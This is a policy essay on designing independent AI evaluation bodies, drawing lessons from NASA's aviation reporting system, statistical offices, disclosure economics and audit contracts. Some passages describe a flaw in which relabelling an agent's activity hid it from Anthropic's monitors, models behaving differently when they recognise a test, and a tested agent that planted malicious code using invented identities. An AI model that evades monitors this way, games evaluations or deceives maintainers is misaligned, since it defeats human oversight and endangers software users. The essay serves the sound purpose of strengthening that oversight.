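A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes an incident on a form that has a detachable strip for the sender's name. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the sender and remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

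FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the sender's name. The FAA may still discover the same mistake from another source, such as radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the sender or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
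- the FAA has not found the sender in violation during the previous five years;
- the sender can prove, usually with the stamped strip, that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity. People in aviation trust the system enough to use it, though it is unclear from the totals how many report to warn others and how many to gain protection. NASA cautions that, because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how often a type of incident occurs. A rise in reports may mean more mistakes or more people willing to admit them. The system's effect on safety is even harder to isolate. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training also improved.

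The protection is useful only because the FAA can punish pilots. If nobody could suspend a licence, pilots would have no use for the stamped strip and one less reason to file a report. The system therefore depends on both collecting reports and enforcing rules, but keeps the two functions in separate agencies.

### The case for joining the functions

Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued against separating measurement from enforcement in 1962. He said that if the Census Bureau held evidence that a company had broken antitrust law, prosecutors should have it, because the government should not play "blind man's buff" with itself. He suspected that the statisticians' talk of confidentiality mostly protected their own agencies. He was responding to a real problem, since under separation officials may know about a danger and be unable to tell the colleagues who could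 stop it.

The EU AI Office is the main example in AI of a body that both evaluates and enforces. It can act on its findings without waiting for another agency to accept them, whereas the NTSB's railway recommendations depend on another agency's acceptance. Few people know how to test an advanced model, so dividing them between an evaluator and a regulator could leave both short of staff. Combining the roles also means that a developer answers one set of questions instead of two.

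Supporters add that fear of punishment can produce honest answers, but American tax data suggest that this depends largely on whether the agency can check them. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1 per cent of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, and about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. The agency collects both figures and can punish misreporting of either. An AI Office that can test a model itself can check some of what a developer tells it, but it is less able to check whether engineers saw something worrying in a model they never released.

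For information that only the developer holds, the outcome depends on how the regulator treats a confession. A developer that cares only about money will disclose a fault if

cost of disclosing + penalty for the disclosed fault < chance of detection × penalty for hiding it

In the invented example from the discussion of deterrence, once inspectors could test the developer's model, disclosing the fault for €40 million was cheaper than hiding it and facing an expected penalty of €45 million. But if the developer also expects disclosure to bring a fine of more than €5 million for the fault itself, hiding it becomes cheaper. A body that can neither fine the developer nor refer the case to anyone who can doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the penalty for hiding the fault as well as the penalty for disclosing it. The developer still saves €40 million by keeping quiet.

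People are most likely to be candid when concealment carries a heavy penalty and an honest report carries little or none. Pilots face roughly this combination. A single agency can offer it too. The European Commission investigates and fines companies for fixing prices, but it can grant full immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, and many of its cartel cases have started that way. The AI Act has no equivalent, although the Commission has some discretion over the size of a fine.

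Even with such a promise, a body that both measures and enforces has two disadvantages. First, companies treat its questions as the start of a legal case. Scammon wanted firms to send in their census returns before their lawyers had considered the implications, and an AI developer's lawyers are unlikely to let engineers speak freely to an office that may fine the company. Second, the regulator has its own record to protect. If it allowed a model on to the market, a later finding that the model is dangerous embarrasses the regulator as well as the developer. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this conflict.

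A compromise between these designs is a single organisation whose evaluators do not pass on what developers tell them in confidence to its enforcement staff, unless it reveals a serious and immediate danger. This barrier would have to be a legal rule, because a developer has little reason to trust an office policy that the next director can change. Capt's conduct at the Census Bureau suggests that even a statute needs officials who are willing to uphold it.

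### Whether developers tell the AI Office less

Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to tell whether developers disclose more to AISI, which cannot punish anyone, than to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, and the AI Office judged them insufficient. That would suggest developers are more open with AISI only if AISI had received fuller documents.

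The most useful comparison would follow the same model at both bodies. For each one, it would record:

- when the developer gave access, counted in days before release;
- whether it supplied a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning;
- which internal test results and incident reports it volunteered, and which it sent only after a request;
- whether its engineers answered questions directly or through lawyers.

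Incidents that later became public would provide a stronger test, because an outsider could then establish what the developer had known. If developers had repeatedly told AISI about such incidents weeks before telling the AI Office, that would be good evidence for the statisticians' view. If they had told neither body, or had told the AI Office more because it could demand answers, that would favor the regulators' view.

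Researchers could also examine whether voluntary disclosures to the AI Office fell once the Commission could enforce the Act, while those to AISI held steady. But the White House's request to withhold models from AISI came only weeks later and could hide such a change. Developers may also disclose more to AISI than to the AI Office for reasons unrelated to punishment, such as AISI's technical reputation or its longer relationship with them.

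Neither body can do this study alone, because each sees only its own files. The developers could, but they have an interest in showing that they tell more to bodies that cannot fine them. An embedded evaluator with access to a company's correspondence with both bodies would be better placed to do it, if the company let the evaluator publish the result.

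## Which features carry over to an AI evaluation body

Most evidence about what makes a fact-finding body effective comes from offices that measure prices, scrutinise budgets or investigate crashes. No published study compares AI evaluation bodies that have a fixed-term head, a right of access or a power to fine with bodies that lack these features. Any judgement about which features carry over is therefore an inference from the older bodies, and it is stronger the more their work resembles testing an AI model.

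### How testing a model differs from measuring prices

A statistical office usually wants a total or an average from thousands of respondents, and if some refuse, it can give more weight to similar people who answered. An AI evaluation body deals with a handful of developers and needs to find the most dangerous model. If four out of five developers open their models to testing, the response rate is 80 per cent, higher than the Labour Force Survey's. But the fifth developer may have the model that matters most, and giving more weight to the other four cannot show what that model does. The small number of developers also makes confidentiality harder to protect. Statisticians can hide a firm's answer inside a total, but readers could probably work out which of five developers a finding concerned.

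A country can enforce its census because the households live under its laws, but most of the developers that AISI wants to test are American and largely beyond the reach of British law.

A firm can look up its turnover to answer a questionnaire, but nobody can look up everything a new model is able to do, so testers have to draw it out with well-chosen tasks, suitable tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails to break into a server may be unable to do so, or the testers may have run out of time. Testers' knowledge of the surrounding systems also matters. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a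 single setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitors. METR thought that some flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research which found that the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 referred to being evaluated in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20 per cent later. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test misleads the evaluator, much as a shop would distort a price index by holding down its prices only because it was in the sample. Bad behaviour can also appear partway through training and then disappear from view, so testers who see only the released version may miss it.

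A statistical office can publish almost any total that does not expose an individual, but an evaluator that finds a way to get weapons advice from a model cannot safely publish the method. In an article summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for dangerous data sets and techniques for getting round safeguards.

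The last difference is how quickly findings go out of date. Last year's inflation rate will still describe last year in ten years' time, but a finding about a model may no longer hold once the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions change. A European firm can negotiate for three months before a statistical office's request becomes binding, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks later.

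### When silence counts as bad news

A single refusal can hide a lot, so it matters what outsiders conclude from it. In a simple model economists use, a developer has a test result and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie about it. Customers, investors and governments then estimate the AI system's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer wants their estimate to be as high as possible.

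Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a developer does not benefit from withholding a result if everyone knows it has one. Suppose all developers with results below 0.5 stay silent. The audience will value a silent developer's model at 0.25, the average for that group, so a developer with a result of 0.4 does better by publishing. Once the better developers in the group publish, the average for the rest falls, and the next developer has a reason to publish. This continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

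*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the developer has and the developer cannot prove that it has none. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model of this case, a result exists only with some probability, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that has no result.

Let t be the value that the audience puts on a silent developer's model. A developer with a result above t publishes it, and one with a result below t keeps quiet. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the silent group consists of a share 1 − p of developers with no result, whose average quality is 1/2, and a share pt who are hiding a result, whose average quality is t/2. The audience's estimate has to equal the average for the whole group:

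t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p)

The share of developers that stay silent equals s, and the share of silent developers that are hiding something equals 1 − s.

| Probability that a result exists | Developers withhold results below | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
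|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If only half of developers have a result, a developer with a very poor result of 0.05 can stay silent and the audience will still value its model at 0.41, because most silent developers have no result to disclose. If 99 per cent have a result, the audience will value the silent developer's model at only 0.09.

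### What a public register would change

An evaluation body could publish a register of every test it completes, every request for access it makes and every refusal it receives, even if it keeps the results confidential. Readers could then see which developers have a result to publish, and they would take a developer's silence as a sign that its result was bad, as in Grossman and Milgrom's model. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about any existing register.

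The register would need to be nearly complete. If 50 of 100 developers have a test result and there is no register, about 21 of the 50 hide it. If a register lists 80 per cent of tests, the 40 listed developers publish, and ten of the 60 unlisted developers have a result. The audience therefore sees a one-in-six chance that an unlisted developer has a result, and the threshold for publishing rises from 0.41 to 0.48. Only about five results stay hidden, but the audience now has less reason to suspect a developer that keeps its test off the register. A developer that expects a bad result would therefore prefer to test privately.

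The register should list requests and refusals as well as completed tests, because a real developer can refuse to be tested, whereas Dye's model treats whether a result exists as a matter of chance. If AISI listed only completed tests, readers could not tell a developer that refused from one that AISI had never asked.

Mythos 5.1 is an example of what such an entry would have to record. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. The public learned this from the *Financial Times* about a week after the launch, and Anthropic gave no reason.

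Some readers might have suspected a bad result. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that a few weeks earlier AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access.

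But Anthropic did publish an unflattering result of its own, that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Another possible explanation for the refusal is that the White House reportedly wanted to see new models first, but this does not explain why AISI could test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. A refusal is much weaker evidence about a model if a government requested it than if the developer chose it, so the register should give the developer's stated reason or record that the developer gave none.

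### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that publishing has no drawbacks. If a result contains dangerous details or trade secrets, a developer may withhold even a good result, which makes silence harder to interpret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that uncertainty about disclosure costs can lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically, the opposite of what Dye's model predicts. An evaluator can reduce the problem by agreeing on a short public summary that omits the dangerous details, so that a developer cannot use them as a reason to publish nothing.

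It also assumes that the audience rewards safety. Customers who want a model for security work may treat evidence that it can break into computers as an advertisement, and many of the people misuse would harm are not customers. The audience that matters for safety may be a few governments and insurers, which can demand the result in private.

A real developer also has many results, and can publish the five best of twenty tests without lying about any of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* finds that unravelling also fails in a theoretical model where the sender can cut off part of a long record. The register would therefore have to list each test separately, with its date, the version of the AI model, and some description of how hard the testers tried.

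Developers can respond to a register by testing less, which Dye's model does not allow for. If withholding a completed test's result would hurt a developer, it may prefer not to run the test. Listing refused requests for outside testing limits this, but developers can still neglect their own tests.

Finally, *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later result of Dye's in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller hid something will pay more for an asset when the seller says nothing about it, which makes silence more attractive. The paper also discusses a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which a loss of reputation makes sellers disclose their very worst news. By inference, a fine that a developer pays to the state should not have the effect Dye found, because it does not compensate the customer.

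### How each feature has to change

A fixed term protects the head of a state body from ministers, but only a statute can make that protection last. An employment contract can promise five years, but a government that can remove the head without giving a reason, or close the body, can end the contract early by paying compensation. In the United States, giving the body power over private companies might also prevent Congress from protecting its head from removal, if judges extended the reasoning in *Slaughter*. A non-profit evaluator is not under a minister's control, but it depends on developers for access, and they are also likely future employers of its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, like those for nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors. They concede that this would make recruitment harder, and that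 excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because few people have the expertise.

Control of method carries over almost unchanged, and a contract can secure it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures, not just check the ones a company has chosen. The main change is in how much is published. A statistical office publishes its methods so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, but if an evaluator published its test questions, a developer could train its next model on them. The evaluator can instead publish its procedure, keep the questions secret and let another evaluator repeat the work in confidence. It also needs enough control over the scope of the evaluation for its choice of method to matter. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only for one training run and within agreed limits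 on access and resources.

An AI evaluation body needs a statutory right of access, but a broader one than statisticians have. Statisticians who request tax records need only receive the file, while a tester may need weeks with a model, including earlier saved versions and one without safeguards, and engineers to answer questions. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the code does not define this in practice, and proposes a set of access levels. It also reports that evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler standard that adapts as models change. Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors see, and the company should give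 a specific reason for refusing anything else they request.

Testers also need early access. Tests after release can still find faults, but earlier tests let the developer fix them before launch. Ticong reports that Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government testers access to its systems at several stages of development and had drawn on their findings when changing its defences.

The publication calendar has to work differently because the developer chooses the launch date. A body could promise a summary within a fixed number of days of each release or serious incident, whatever the result, and a general report at least every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. A developer that sees a security flaw early can repair it, whereas ministers who see bad unemployment figures early can prepare excuses. When METR found a fault that had left some of the activity of Anthropic's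 agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The evaluator should therefore show its findings to the developer first and set a deadline for corrections, after which the developer has no right to delay publication. Even if a state body has a contract with the developer, its own government could still stop the reports, as happened to CAISI.

An AI evaluation body needs different secrecy rules for the companies that supply its information. The statistical-purpose rule protects everything that identifies a firm, but a safety finding is useful only if people know which model it concerns. An evaluator can instead protect trade secrets and the identities of employees who speak to it. Contracts can provide much of this protection by requiring evaluators to use company laptops and limiting what they copy, but they offer less protection against the courts. Charnock and colleagues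 warn that incident reports and unredacted documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. Congress fixed a similar problem in 1962 by protecting companies' own copies of their census forms, which suggests that protection against compelled disclosure needs a statute.

Fines and bans also need a statute, and the experience of statistical bodies suggests giving those powers to a separate regulator. Governments have some weaker leverage as customers. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring audits in public procurement, especially for health and defence. A government can refuse to buy from a foreign developer without having jurisdiction over it, though the developer can ignore the threat if the contract is small. An evaluator can also state publicly that it can no longer support an earlier conclusion, much as the UK's statistics regulator withdraws its quality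 label.

Clear jurisdiction matters as much in AI evaluation as in statistics. The law should set out a state body's tasks, because a published agreement between agencies lasts only while ministers support it. But no body should have a monopoly on testing, because different evaluators can find different faults, and a developer that turns one away may accept another. Developers that select their own reviewers, as CNA notes Anthropic and OpenAI do, could choose the least demanding. Outsiders who test models uninvited are worse off. They risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

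### Published designs for evaluators and auditors

The designs that companies and researchers published in 2025 and 2026 differ most on who decides whether a test takes place. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that its member developers use outside assessors "where appropriate" to confirm their own evaluations and supply missing expertise. The developer therefore makes the decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped a test because the test was unnecessary or because it did not want the test done.

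Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, as the starting point for all the most capable AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today has to rely partly on claims by the developer that auditors can't verify. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might gain work if governments adopted the proposal, just as the forum's members might avoid scrutiny if governments did not.

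Charnock and colleagues focus on embedded evaluators and prefer a continuous presence to occasional visits. One reason is that a developer that can choose when to commission a review may choose a time when it expects a good result. They cite American precedents such as the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who, like bank examiners, have legal authority that embedded evaluators lack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a formal route for taking unresolved concerns to government may be hard to establish while participation is voluntary.

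Payment is another difference. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so the company being audited chooses its auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then no longer depend on money from the company they were testing, but they would still depend on the industry. A compulsory levy would remove that dependence too, but would need a statute.

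Several proposals give a public or officially backed body the job of supervising private evaluators:

- Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards the government approves and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.
- The draft Great American AI Act would have required developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI. Transformer notes that it would not have forced them to follow the auditor's recommendations.
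- Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help to set requirements for British testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them.
- The EU AI Office asked experts in June 2026 what independence and qualifications it should expect of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Supervising other evaluators would give a weak state body a task that no rival performs, which Wilson advised agency heads to look for, and would spare it from negotiating access to every new model. But its staff might lose their skill at testing if they stopped doing it themselves, and its licence would be of little use to an evaluator that developers refused to admit. Both drawbacks are inferences, since no developer has yet worked under such a system.

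### What a contract can secure

A body without a statute can still ask every developer to sign the same published agreement. It could include:

- access from a fixed number of days before release, on equal terms with the developer's own risk assessors;
- a written reason for every refusal, which the evaluator may publish;
- a deadline for the developer's comments and a short list of grounds for redaction;
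- a promise not to sue evaluators for authorised testing or for reporting through the agreed process;
- a public reply to each recommendation, with a timetable or reasons for rejecting it;
- a notice period before the developer can end the agreement, and the right to publish existing findings afterwards.

Charnock and colleagues propose versions of most of these terms. The notice period and the right to publish after the agreement ends are inferred from AISI's loss of access. Using one agreement for all developers should make evasion easier to see, because the evaluator can list who has signed. Brundage and colleagues also favour standard terms, to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

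Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting developers block findings, but they also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication as long as the evaluator could disclose the purpose and dates of its work. If the disclosure model holds, this clause would do less harm than it seems to, because everyone would know that a result existed and would probably assume the worst. The public still wouldn't learn what had gone wrong.

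Evaluators have so far accepted weaker terms than a contract could give them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An evaluator that insists on stronger terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators can reduce this pressure by agreeing on minimum terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has started to do so.

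A contract cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign it, or force one that has signed to renew. If a developer breaks the agreement, the evaluator can sue, but the model may be off the market before the court decides. The agreement also does not bind third parties, such as the developer's government, whose intervention interrupted AISI's access for 17 days, or people whose computers a test damages. An evaluator that needs access to the developer's next model also has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if the contract gives it editorial control.

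The verdicts in the table are inferences from the records of the older bodies and from these designs.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | What changes for AI | What a body without a statute can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term head | Only with a statute, for a state body | Ties to developers threaten independence as well as ministers | Waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts |
| Control of method | Almost unchanged | The evaluator publishes its procedure but keeps test questions secret | Free choice of tests within an agreed scope |
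| Access right | Only with a statute, and limited by jurisdiction | Access starts before release and includes staff and working systems | Equal access with the developer's own assessors, until the agreement ends |
| Calendar and publication right | In altered form | Dates follow launches and incidents, findings expire, and dangerous details stay out | Deadlines, narrow redactions and no developer veto, but no protection from its own government |
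| Secrecy for the supplier | In altered form | It covers trade secrets and employees' identities, but not the finding | Confidentiality between the parties, but little protection against a court order |
| Sanctions | Only with a statute | A separate regulator imposes them | A public reply to each finding, and pressure from government buyers |
| Clear jurisdiction | Only with a statute, for a state body | The body needs a defined task, not a monopoly on testing | A published agreement between agencies, which ministers can override |
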